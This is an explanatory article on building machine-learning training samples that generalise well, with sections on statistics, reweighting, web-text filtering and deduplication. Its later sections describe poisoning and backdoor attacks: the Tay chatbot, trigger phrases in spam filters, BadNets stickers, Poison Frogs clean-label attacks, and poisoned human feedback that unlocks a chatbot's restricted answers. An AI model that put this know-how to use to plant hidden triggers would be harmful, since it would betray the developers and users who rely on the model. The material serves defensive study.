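# Securing the training sample in machine learning: good generalisation without poisoning

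## What a training sample is and how a model generalises from it

A training sample, also called a training set or learning set, is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. For a spam filter, it is a set of old messages, each labelled "spam" or "legitimate". For a language model, it is a very large body of text in which each word serves as the correct continuation of the words before it. Generalisation is how well a model performs on cases that were not in its training sample. A spam filter must generalise to be useful, because the messages in its training sample already have labels.

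The contents of the sample determine what the model can get right later, so choosing them is a large part of building a good model. Anyone who can alter the sample can also change what the model learns, without touching its code. Securing the sample therefore means keeping it broad enough to generalise from while stopping hostile examples from influencing the result. Practitioners disagree about how to do this, and their disagreement depends on some elementary statistics. Some would guard the data, others would harden the learning method so that a few bad examples do little harm, and others think the effort belongs elsewhere.

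### Fitting a model by its average error

A simple spam filter counts how often each of several thousand words occurs in a message, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and classes the message as spam if the total passes a threshold. Fitting the filter means finding good weights. The training program starts with arbitrary weights, runs the filter over the sample, works out the average error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. A large neural network may have billions of weights rather than thousands, but the loop is much the same. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the underlying problem by its usual name, empirical risk minimisation. The search for a good predictor becomes a search for the one with the lowest average error on the data at hand.

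"Risk" is simply the statistician's word for average error. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, writes the empirical risk of a rule h on a sample S of n examples as

L̂(h, S) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(X₁), Y₁) + … + ℓ(h(Xₙ), Yₙ)]

Each X is the content of an example and each Y its correct label; h(X) is the rule's prediction, and ℓ is the loss, a number for how bad a given mistake is. The true risk is

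L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

where E stands for the average over the whole population of cases that the model could meet, each weighted by how often it occurs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical risk is the share of errors in the sample, and the true risk is the probability that the rule errs on the next case.

Someone has to choose the loss, which sets how heavily each kind of error counts. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner, while missing a real fire costs a house worth 3,000,000. An alarm that rarely errs can still be a bad one if its few errors are missed fires. The kind of error matters even more when an attacker causes errors deliberately.

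*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that only the empirical risk can be measured; the true risk stays unknown in practice. Builders therefore reduce the empirical risk and hope that the true risk falls with it. The difference between the two, called the generalisation gap, can be very large. For example, suppose a filter gives each new message the label of the most similar message in the training sample. It makes no errors on the training sample, since every message is most similar to itself (provided that no two identical messages carry opposite labels). It does worse on new messages, because a single atypical example can decide the label of every message that resembles it. Seldin asks his readers to imagine a hospital that diagnoses them from the single past patient with the closest symptoms, though most people would want the doctors to look at several.

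A rule overfits when it matches accidents of the sample that will not recur in new cases. Selection alone can cause this. Seldin compares training to an archery trial in which each candidate shoots once and the best shot earns a place in the competition. A trial with a handful of candidates will probably find a decent archer, but if thousands of poor archers take part, one is bound to hit the bullseye by luck. Training also selects from an enormous number of candidate rules, so the chosen rule's score on the sample is partly luck. More data helps, but Seldin warns that it does not always solve the problem, because a model with billions of parameters gives the training program so many rules to select from.

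For this reason, builders usually split the data into three parts. They fit the model on a training set, compare versions on a validation set that played no part in the fitting, and hold back a test set for one final measurement. Calling data a test set does not ensure that it is used only once. If a team dislikes its test result, switches to another method and reports the better of the two scores, it has used the test set for selection, and the reported score is likely to be too good. Whole research fields do the same thing when many groups try their methods on one public dataset and publish the best results. Seldin thinks this has happened to many of the popular public datasets.

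### What a test result is worth

For a rule that nobody changes once the test begins, there is something firmer than hope. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits how far an average over n independent random cases is likely to stray from the true average. For losses between 0 and 1,

P(|L̂(h, S) − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 test cases and a gap ε of 5 percentage points, or 0.05, the exponent is 2 × 1,000 × 0.0025 = 5, and 2e^(−5) is about 0.013. The chance that the measured error and the true error differ by five points or more is therefore at most about 1.3%. This probability is over the possible draws of the test set, so at most about 1.3% of the sets of 1,000 cases that the tester might have drawn would give a measured error that far from the true one.

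The formula does not include the size of the population or the complexity of the rule, so a thousand cases serve as well for a billion messages as for a million. Narrowing the gap to one point at the same confidence takes 25,000 cases. If a tester tries ten rules on the same 1,000 cases, the bound on the chance that at least one score misses by more than the allowed gap rises to about 13%. With a hundred rules, the bound passes 100% and is useless. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains, the inequality covers a trained model if the tester measures its error on a set independent of the one used for fitting. It therefore applies to the error on a separate test set but not to the training error.

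All of this assumes that the tester draws the cases independently and at random from the population on which the model will be used. Textbooks call such cases "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed. Seldin describes two ways this assumption fails. If the cases depend on one another, the measured error may approach the true error more slowly than the formula predicts, or never. If they come from a different population, the test measures the wrong quantity.

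Biased collection makes a test measure the wrong quantity, even when the collector means no harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company takes its 1,000 test messages from English-speaking customers, although half of its mail is in other languages. If the filter errs on 4% of the English messages and 30% of the rest, its true error is 17%. The test will probably give a figure near 4%, and Hoeffding's inequality will still hold, but only for English mail. Adding a million messages from the same customers would only bring the estimate closer to 4%.

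*Experimental Design for Bathymetry Editing* (2020) describes a project on seafloor depth measurements that began with the standard design of collecting as much data as possible, shuffling it, and splitting it at random into a training set and a test set. The design failed in two ways, which the team called sequentiality and diversity. Sequentiality broke the assumption of independence, and diversity broke the assumption of a single distribution. Independence matters here because, when neighbouring measurements resemble each other, shuffling puts near-copies in both sets, so the test partly repeats the training.

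Even a random sample can go out of date. Distribution shift is a difference between the population that supplied the sample and the one the model encounters in use, such as new slang, a new type of camera or customers in another country. Models that rely on shortcuts, which are cues that happened to accompany the right answer in the sample, are especially vulnerable to it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) treats distribution shift as a threat to the definition of true risk. That seems right, since true risk is an expectation over one fixed population, and once the population changes the test no longer has a single number to estimate. Sometimes the model causes the shift. In Seldin's example, engineers use past data to predict congestion on a network link and then reroute traffic according to the predictions, which makes the predictions wrong.

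An attacker breaks the assumption more thoroughly because they don't draw examples at random at all. Seldin gives spam as an example of a setting where we cannot assume that new messages come from the same distribution as old ones. An attacker who can write to the training sample can also choose examples for their effect on the model. The fitted rule then has a low average error on a mixture of the real population and the attacker's examples. If the attacker adds these examples before the data is randomly split into training and test sets, some of them end up in the test set too, where the attacker's preferred answers count as correct.

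### Poisoning, backdoors and two ways of counting

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Crude poisoning is meant to make the model worse in general. CNIL's *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA* (2022), a dossier from the innovation laboratory of the French data protection authority, gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016 a group from the forum 4chan flooded it with abusive messages, and in under ten hours Tay went from behaving like an ordinary teenager to behaving like an extremist.

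A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present, which makes it harder to notice. The trigger can be a word, a visual pattern or a whole situation. The CNIL dossier gives the example of a malware detector that passes any file as harmless if it contains a certain string of characters. CNIL defines the term by the attacker's access, saying that those who plant backdoors can at least access the model and retrain it, whereas poisoners can only access the data. This distinction is hard to maintain, because write access to the data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

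A simple spam filter, for example, might score each phrase by the share of training messages containing it that are labelled legitimate. Suppose the training sample holds 10,000 messages, and an attacker adds 50 more, all labelled legitimate and all containing a nonsense phrase found in none of the others. The phrase then gets a perfect score, which pushes any spam containing it strongly towards the inbox. The filter sorts most other mail as before. The poison count, the number of poisoned examples, is 50. The poison share, their proportion of the whole sample, is 50 in 10,050, or about 0.5%.

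If the unpoisoned part of the sample grows to a million messages, none of which contains the phrase, the poisoned share falls to about 0.005%. The record of the phrase is still 50 out of 50, however, and the backdoor works as well as before. The same number of poisoned messages has much less effect on the record of a common word. If "invoice" occurs in 2,000 of the original messages, half of them legitimate, 50 poisoned messages raise its record from 50% to just over 51%, and in a sample a hundred times larger the effect almost disappears.

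So one attack on this filter depends on the number of poisoned examples, and the other depends on their share of the sample. Real models are not tables of phrases, and only experiments can settle which number matters for them. If it is the share, a developer can dilute the poison by collecting more honest data. If it is the count, the attacker needs no more poisoned examples as the sample grows.

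An ordinary test will almost certainly miss the backdoor in the toy filter. If one honest message in ten million contains the nonsense phrase, a random test set of 1,000 messages has about a one in ten thousand chance of including it. The measured error is accurate and Hoeffding's inequality holds for ordinary mail, but the attacker puts the phrase into every message they send. To measure the backdoor, a tester has to know or guess the trigger, add it to test messages, and record the attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts in which the planted behaviour appears.

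### The stages of training

Large models usually learn in stages, each with its own sample. Pretraining comes first and uses a very large corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set suited to a particular purpose. *AI System Security* (Félicien Vallet, 2022) gives the example of GoogLeNet, a general image-recognition model that developers can adapt to detect cancerous tumours with far less data than training from scratch would need. Post-training means all the training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning and, for a chatbot, commonly training on people's ratings of its answers.

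Fifty poisoned examples are a tiny share of a pretraining corpus, but added to a fine-tuning set of 1,000 they make up nearly 5% of it. Who can add poisoned examples also depends on the training stage, since a stranger who can put a page on the web may have no way to add examples to a company's private fine-tuning set.

### Protecting the data and protecting the method

Vallet, who heads the work on AI at CNIL, published his article in January 2022 on the site of the authority's laboratory. In it he proposes a simple scheme for securing the learning process at two levels, the training data and the learning method. In the toy filter, protecting the data means keeping the 50 messages out, or finding and deleting them. Protecting the method means changing how the filter learns, so that 50 messages cannot determine a verdict even if they get in.

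The filter that copies the label of the most similar message illustrates the second level more clearly. One poisoned message is enough to make it mislabel a new one. If the filter instead takes a majority vote among the five most similar messages, the attacker needs three. But the same vote can mislabel a legitimate kind of message that occurs only twice in the sample, so the added resistance to poisoning may make the filter less accurate on rare cases.

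The division is less tidy in the article's details than in its outline. Vallet's list for the learning method mixes techniques meant to resist corrupted data with ordinary engineering, some of which mainly saves memory. CNIL's own guidance has since moved away from the division. CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2026) refers readers to the laboratory's article and calls the measures on training data paramount, but it groups its advice under training data, development, operation and "transversal" measures, with no separate heading for the learning method.

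Vallet acknowledges the limits of the first level. He writes that developers must always find an acceptable compromise between performance and robustness, and he concedes that "none of" the measures he lists for the data "offer formal guarantees" of protection against every poisoning attack.

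## Composing a sample that supports generalisation

A test result holds only for the population that supplied the test cases, so designing a sample starts with describing the cases the model will handle in use. For a company's spam filter, developers would write down whose mail it will sort, in which languages and over what period. CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) tells developers who copy data from websites to define precise collection criteria before they start, because data protection law allows them to gather only the personal data they need. The criteria also help accuracy, since without them nobody can tell which cases are missing.

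### Listing the groups and sizing them

A low average error can hide a group on which the model does badly. Suppose a filter errs on 2% of the messages from group A and 20% of those from group B. If 90% of the test messages come from A, the test reports an error of

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

If the company then uses the filter on mail that comes equally from both groups, the error is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

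The filter is the same, and so is its error on each group. Only the proportions have changed.

Builders list the groups on which a model might behave differently, such as languages or types of camera, and measure its error on each. They can't test every combination of attributes, because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, most with few or no examples. Choosing which groups to measure therefore takes some knowledge of the subject.

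Hoeffding's inequality applies to each group separately. A random sample of 1,000 messages contains only about 100 from B, and for 100 cases and a gap of five points the formula gives a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Random sampling would need about 10,000 messages to reach 1,000 from B. It usually takes fewer messages to draw a fixed number from each group (stratified sampling) and correct the proportions afterwards.

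No comparably simple formula gives the number of training examples a group needs. Builders can instead train on growing portions of the group's examples and check whether the error on fresh cases from that group is still falling.

### Collecting, labelling and splitting

Vallet suggests limiting how much data is collected from any single source, such as one region, person or IP address, so that no category is over-represented. This also limits how much one attacker can contribute. CNIL also wants the proportions between classes to be "well balanced". However, if spam is 5% of real mail but half of the sample, the filter will greatly overestimate how likely a message is to be spam, and someone will have to adjust its threshold before use.

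Labelling can add patterns that don't exist outside the sample. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe a case from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers helped to produce the data, and the contradictions contain words like "never" and "nobody" unusually often. A model can therefore predict "contradiction" from a single word. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have a second sentence that contains a negation word and follows from the first. The team also dropped pairs on which the annotators had reached no consensus. This is standard practice, but it removes ambiguous cases that may still occur in use.

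Builders should remove duplicates before they split the data, or copies of one message will land in both the training set and the test set. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies, such as a newsletter that greets each of a thousand customers by name, are harder. It is safer to split by source, keeping all the mail from one sender on the same side. If the filter will sort future mail, builders should also split by date, training on messages up to June and testing on those from July. CNIL recommends recording who acquired the data, how and when, and a team without such a record cannot make either split.

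These splits often give lower scores than a random split, but the scores are closer to the performance users will get. However, a split by date can only reveal changes that have already happened. CNIL's examples of drift include a system that could no longer detect faces once people began wearing masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. No earlier test set would have contained enough masks to reveal this problem.

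### Correcting a sample with the wrong proportions

If the sample already exists and its proportions are wrong, the tester can correct the estimate by importance weighting. Each case counts more or less according to how common its group is in use:

L̂_w = (1/n) × [w(g₁) × ℓ₁ + … + w(gₙ) × ℓₙ], with w(g) = q(g) / p(g)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on case i and gᵢ is that case's group. For a group g, p(g) is its share of the sample and q(g) is its share of the cases in use.

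In the example above, a sample of 1,000 messages would typically contain 900 from A, with 18 errors, and 100 from B, with 20 errors. The weight for A is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the weight for B is 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted errors come to 10 for A and 100 for B. Dividing the total of 110 by 1,000 gives 11%, the correct error rate for use where A and B each supply half of the messages.

The method fails if a group is absent from the sample, because the group's share p(g) is then zero and its weight is undefined. The error on that group was never measured, so it cannot be calculated from the sample.

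It also works badly when the weights are very large. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 messages come from B. Each then has a weight of 50, so each error on B moves the estimate by five points. The true error is still 11%, but about one sample in nine will contain no errors on B, giving an estimate near 1%. About one in eight will contain four or more, giving an estimate of 21% or higher.

A less obvious assumption is that the sampled cases represent their own group. If all the messages from B came from one town, weighting would correct B's share of the sample, but the sample would still lack messages from the rest of B.

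### Shortcuts and the Waterbirds experiments

Builders can use the same weights in training by minimising the weighted average error instead of the unweighted one. It is harder to predict whether this helps a neglected group. The Waterbirds experiments by Sagawa and colleagues are the standard test.

The team cut photographs of birds out of their backgrounds and pasted them onto new ones. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 images showed waterbirds on land. The model had to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and it could get 95% of the training images right from the background alone. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

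A ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, learned to classify every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was only 60.0%. That group makes up about 1.2% of the training images, so its 40% error rate adds only about half a percentage point to the average error.

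Sagawa and colleagues then compared three ways of training, tuning each to do well on its worst group. Standard training minimises the average error. Reweighting draws from every group with equal probability, so in Waterbirds the 56 rare images make up a quarter of the draws. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the highest error of any group. They also compared the methods on MultiNLI and on CelebA, where the model predicts hair colour from celebrity faces and blond men are rare.

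| Test accuracy (%) | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image tasks, reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy but lowered average accuracy by about two points. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than standard training on both measures. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the model overemphasised the rare group there and so did worse on the others.

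Weights can also have no effect. A network that fits every training example perfectly has no error left on the rare group, so multiplying that error by 100 changes nothing. The team therefore had to stop the networks from fitting the sample perfectly, either by penalising large parameters or by ending training early. On its own, this made results on the rare group worse. With a strong penalty, standard training reached only 21.3% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, because it kept average accuracy high by fitting the common images instead of the rare ones. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 84.6%.

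Even then, generalising to small groups remains hard. The model with 84.6% worst-group accuracy was 15.4 points less accurate in testing than in training on the smallest group, but only 1.0 point less accurate on the largest. To allow for this, the team added C/√n to each group's training error, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

These results depended on knowledge and data that a real project may not have. The team knew which shortcut to look for, had a group label for every training image, and tuned its settings on a validation set with balanced backgrounds. Rough group labels can still help, however. When the team replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the exact labels and 37.8%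 for standard training.

### Filtering web text for language models

Language models have so many uses that nobody can write a full list of groups and set a quota for each. Researchers instead compare whole training samples by experiment. The historical reference is *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which fixed the training recipe at each of several model sizes, changed only the data, and scored the resulting models on 53 tests. Its raw material was 240 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its CORE score averages the results of 22 of the tests on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

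For models with 1.4 billion parameters, cleaning the text with simple rules gave a CORE score of 27.5, and adding the best quality filter raised it to 30.2. This filter was a small classifier that Li and colleagues trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The choice of good examples had a large effect. At about 7 billion parameters, using instructions with answers and popular explanations from Reddit as the good examples gave a score of 41.0, while using Wikipedia gave 35.7.

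A gain like this could come from test questions that had leaked into the training text. Li and colleagues searched that text for questions from two well-known tests, deleted the matches and trained again. The scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on one test and from 77.9 to 78.4 on the other, so leaked questions are an unlikely explanation.

More recent work agrees that filtering can help. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models of several sizes, trained on 172 billion tokens, did significantly better on eight tests when the text was filtered than when it was selected at random. There is less agreement on how strict a filter should be. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, because very small collections of excellent text lack diversity. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), however, reports that in experiments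 on German, several passes over a small, high-quality subset consistently beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered mixture.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes much further and concludes that "with enough compute, the best data filter is no data filter". This contradicts the other findings less than it seems to. The same paper concedes that unfiltered text gives worse results at low computing budgets, and that only large, sufficiently trained models close the gap. On this evidence, a quality filter is mostly a way to save computation. For a team with a limited budget, that is a good reason to use one. (Whether filtering keeps out an attacker's text is a separate matter.)

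### Repeated text

Li and colleagues compared two methods of removing duplicates and found that their CORE scores were within 0.2 points of each other. Later experiments measured how much the remaining repetition harms models. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on samples in which 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of repeated documents. The team kept this share fixed and varied only how many times the pool repeated.

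Repetition did the most damage at intermediate pool sizes and repeat counts. For the largest model, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times, which left it performing only as well as a model trained without repetition using 67% of the computation. Repeating a large pool a few times did less harm, as did repeating a tiny one thousands of times. This is probably because memorising a tiny pool takes little of the model's capacity, while a large pool repeated a few times is still close to ordinary text. Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the 67% as a point estimate because it depends on a curve fitted to six training runs, and they consider the finding that damage peaks at intermediate values more reliable.

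Repetition in the training sample also makes models reproduce text word for word. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from the text that models process in use, Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that deleting repeated passages cut this memorisation about tenfold.

Two documents can also be duplicates in meaning without sharing a sentence. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the parameter changes that a document and its translation produce in training. In weak models the two changes had little in common. In more capable models they pointed in increasingly similar directions, so the translation taught the model less that was new. The team summarises this in a simplified formula for the effective number of examples:

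n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how far the model treats two versions of one meaning as the same. With 10 million documents and 1 million meanings, a model with ρ = 0.1 has about 5 million effective examples. A better model, with ρ = 0.9, has about 1 million, so the same sample is effectively smaller for it.

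Deduplication need not reduce every passage to a single copy. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined passages that still recurred in a web corpus after duplicate documents had been removed. Passages with more than 20 copies were mostly page templates, advertisements and copyright notices. Those with two to four copies included ordinary paragraphs and reasonable quotations, and at the level of single lines they made up 21.8% of the text. The team's rule for how many copies to keep starts from the formula C(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1), where C is the number of copies and N sets the strictness. With N = 100, it keeps nearly both copies of a passage that occurs twice, but only about 3 of 500. A further adjustment removes more copies of long passages. Models trained on the resulting corpus had the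 best overall performance of the settings tested.

Removing duplicates also lets developers choose which data to repeat. For the open language model *K2-V2* (2025), developers removed about 17% of documents as exact duplicates, then removed near-duplicates before repeating selected sources.

### Mixing sources

How much of each source to include depends on what else is in the sample. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with books, Wikipedia, code and other curated sources. This raised the CORE score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text came from C4, an older and less carefully filtered dataset, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when they used their own best-filtered web text.

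Teams therefore search for a good mixture by trial. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method they developed for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts test results from the proportions, and choose the mixture with the best predicted result. Models with 1 million parameters were too small to rank the mixtures reliably. Chen and colleagues tried the method on 64 groups of data, using models with 1 billion parameters. Their best mixture improved the average test result by 12.0% compared with taking each group in proportion to its size, and reached the same final performance in about a third of the training steps.

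Trials like these can mislead when good data is scarce. Suppose the full training run will use 8 billion tokens, 20% of them from a high-quality set of 100 million. The run will go through that set 16 times. A trial one sixteenth as long, with the same proportions, goes through it only once. The trial doesn't show the harm from repetition, so its results favour using too much of the good data.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested a simple remedy, shrinking the high-quality set by the same factor as the trial. In the example, the set falls to 6.25 million tokens and the trial again makes 16 passes. With a model of 1.17 billion parameters and a mixture of Wikipedia articles and web text, an ordinary short trial missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points, while the corrected trial missed it by 10. Ordinary trials did as well as the corrected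 one only when the team combined several of different lengths, and four of them used 94% as many tokens as the full run. The team measured success only on curated text, so a model meant for messier material might need a different mixture.

### Training on model output

Builders who run short of text can have a model generate more. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training sample, trained the next model on that sample, and repeated the process. The models got worse over the generations and lost rare content early, a decline usually called model collapse.

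Rare content is easily lost when a model is trained on another model's outputs. Suppose one kind of example makes up 1 in 1,000 of a model's outputs, and the next model is trained on 1,000 of them. The chance that none of them is of the rare kind is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model cannot learn to produce the rare kind, so every later generation lacks it too.

In this example, the loss becomes permanent only because each generation discards the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) raises this objection and compares replacing the old sample with adding new output to it. For a simple linear model, the paper proves that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation value if the data accumulates. Experiments with language models showed the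 same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much milder damage when they kept a tenth of the original data, so the two papers disagree mainly about which procedure resembles real practice. A developer who archives the original sample and keeps training on it has good reason to expect no collapse of this kind.

Generated text may still add less than its volume suggests. Kazdan and colleagues measured how closely each document in a corpus resembles its nearest neighbour in meaning. Near-duplicates began to build up faster than expected in ordinary web text once the corpus was very large, and at about a tenth of the size in a fully synthetic corpus of 44 million documents. Keeping the original data also requires knowing which data is original, but a page copied from the web today rarely comes with a reliable record of whether a person or a model wrote it.

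## Where a training sample can be attacked, and what an attacker can achieve

If a web page has no reliable record of its author, someone may have written it to mislead a model. Labellers, users and staff can also add or change training examples, and the damage they can do depends on which part of an example they control.

### Who can write to the sample

Suppose a holiday website shows a photograph of a dog with a caption. The site's owner can change either at any time, and so can anyone who breaks into the site or buys its address after the owner stops paying for it.

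A dataset maintainer then adds the photograph to a collection. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many maintainers publish only an index of each picture's web address and caption. Developers who reuse the collection download the pictures themselves, often years later and with a program that a third party wrote. The maintainer can therefore change the index, and whoever wrote the program can change what it saves.

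A contractor who labels pictures for a classifier can attach a wrong label but usually can't alter the picture. The owner of the website that hosts the picture can alter only the picture. For a chatbot, contractors also write sample answers and rate the answers the model gives. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that developers may deliberately gather these answers and ratings from many people. They cite work in which poisoned human feedback planted a phrase that unlocks a chatbot's restricted answers.

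Some systems keep learning after release. A spam filter that learns from incoming messages and from clicks on a "not spam" button accepts training examples from anyone with an email account. Attackers can also watch how the filter reacts and try again, which is much harder when the developer has stopped adding to the training sample.

Some developers use another model to generate part of their training sample. If that model has a backdoor, or if its prompt includes an attacker's web page, it can add bad examples to the sample. The provenance record, which shows where each example came from, might then trace them only to the developer's own generation program.

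In federated training, many parties train one model without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy on its own examples and sends the changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. The examples never reach the server, so nobody there can inspect them for poison. A participant can also send harmful parameter changes directly, without training on poisoned examples, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. They report that degrading the shared model's overall performance usually takes a large percentage of the participants. A smaller group can plant a backdoor, but most such backdoors fade if the group stops taking part regularly.

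Insiders have the widest access. An employee of the developer may be able to change examples, labels and the training program, and a company that trains a model for a customer can do the same. Checks on incoming data don't stop someone who makes changes afterwards.

### What the attacker wants

Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning of ordinary classifiers by its aim. Availability poisoning makes a model worse on all kinds of input, until people can no longer rely on it. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, was an availability attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms, and a study of spam filters followed in 2008. The simplest version adds examples with wrong labels, but these may have to make up a large share of the sample. The attack is fairly easy to notice, because accuracy on an ordinary test falls.

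Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a small number of chosen cases, such as one person's face or one company's mail. An ordinary test will probably miss the change, as it would miss a backdoor. The attacker has nothing more to do after training, because the model gets the chosen cases wrong when they come up in normal use. The target can also be a group of similar cases, and the number of poisoned examples then grows with the size of the group.

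A backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger, which makes it more flexible than a targeted error. But someone has to put the trigger into both the training data and the data that the model receives in use. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both.

The line between the two aims is less clear for language models. The taxonomy classifies an attack as targeted poisoning if it makes a model give bad summaries whenever a query contains a particular word. Under the definition used so far, that word is a trigger and the attack is a backdoor. A more useful distinction is who will supply the word. An attacker who chooses a nonsense string has to type it or trick someone else into typing it. If the trigger is the name of a medicine or a politician, ordinary users will type it every day, so the attacker needs no access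 to the finished system.

### BadNets and altered labels

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard early example of a backdoor, a road-sign recogniser trained to misread stop signs. The attacker in this scenario is a company that trains a network for a customer. The company controls the whole training process, and the customer checks the finished network only on their own test pictures.

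The team started from a dataset of 8,612 images of American traffic signs. They copied some of the images, added a small sticker to the sign in each copy, and labelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits. They trained one network for each of three stickers.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without a sticker (%) | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
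| Accuracy on speed-limit signs without a sticker (%) | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stop signs with a sticker read as speed limits (%) | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues describe the average accuracy of the poisoned networks as comparable to that of the honest one, so a customer who checked only the average would probably accept them. The second row shows that all three poisoned networks were worse at recognising speed-limit signs, by 12 points for the bomb, and a customer who measured each class separately might have questioned the drop.

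The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. When the team photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor would survive further training. They retrained the last layers of a poisoned network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer adapting the network might do. The retrained network was right on 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. For a network that had never been poisoned, the sticker lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2%. Some of the backdoor's effect had survived, but it was much weaker. They could strengthen it only by editing the network's weights directly, so the stronger result is not an effect of poisoned data alone.

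*BadNets* is weaker evidence about attackers who can only add examples. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the training settings to make the attack work, which an outsider could not do. They also reported success with 10% of the training images poisoned, but few outsiders could contribute that much to a large sample. Later experiments needed far smaller shares. In one, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models.

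Triggers have become more varied since then. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, list single words, whole sentences and writing styles as triggers in text. In models that take pictures and text, the trigger can be a mismatch between the two, such as a description that gives an object the wrong colour. A search for one odd string or image patch would miss triggers like these.

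### Poison Frogs and correct labels

Anyone who looked through the *BadNets* training pictures would find stop signs labelled as speed limits. Attackers also often can't set the labels. For example, a company that trains a malware detector may accept files from strangers but label them with its own antivirus software. Attacks that leave the labels correct are called clean-label attacks, and *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed how effective they can be.

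An image network first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer chooses a class from them. The team picked one photograph of a fish as the target, then altered a photograph of a dog very slightly, so that people still saw the same dog but its features came close to those of the fish. A careful labeller would correctly call the altered picture a dog. To fit that label, training has to shift the boundary between the two classes so that the altered picture falls on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its features are almost the same.

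In the main experiment, the team retrained only the last layer of an existing network to separate dogs from fish, using 1,800 clean photographs and one poisoned photograph. They repeated this 1,099 times, each with a different target image, and the network always misclassified the target. Its accuracy on other pictures fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

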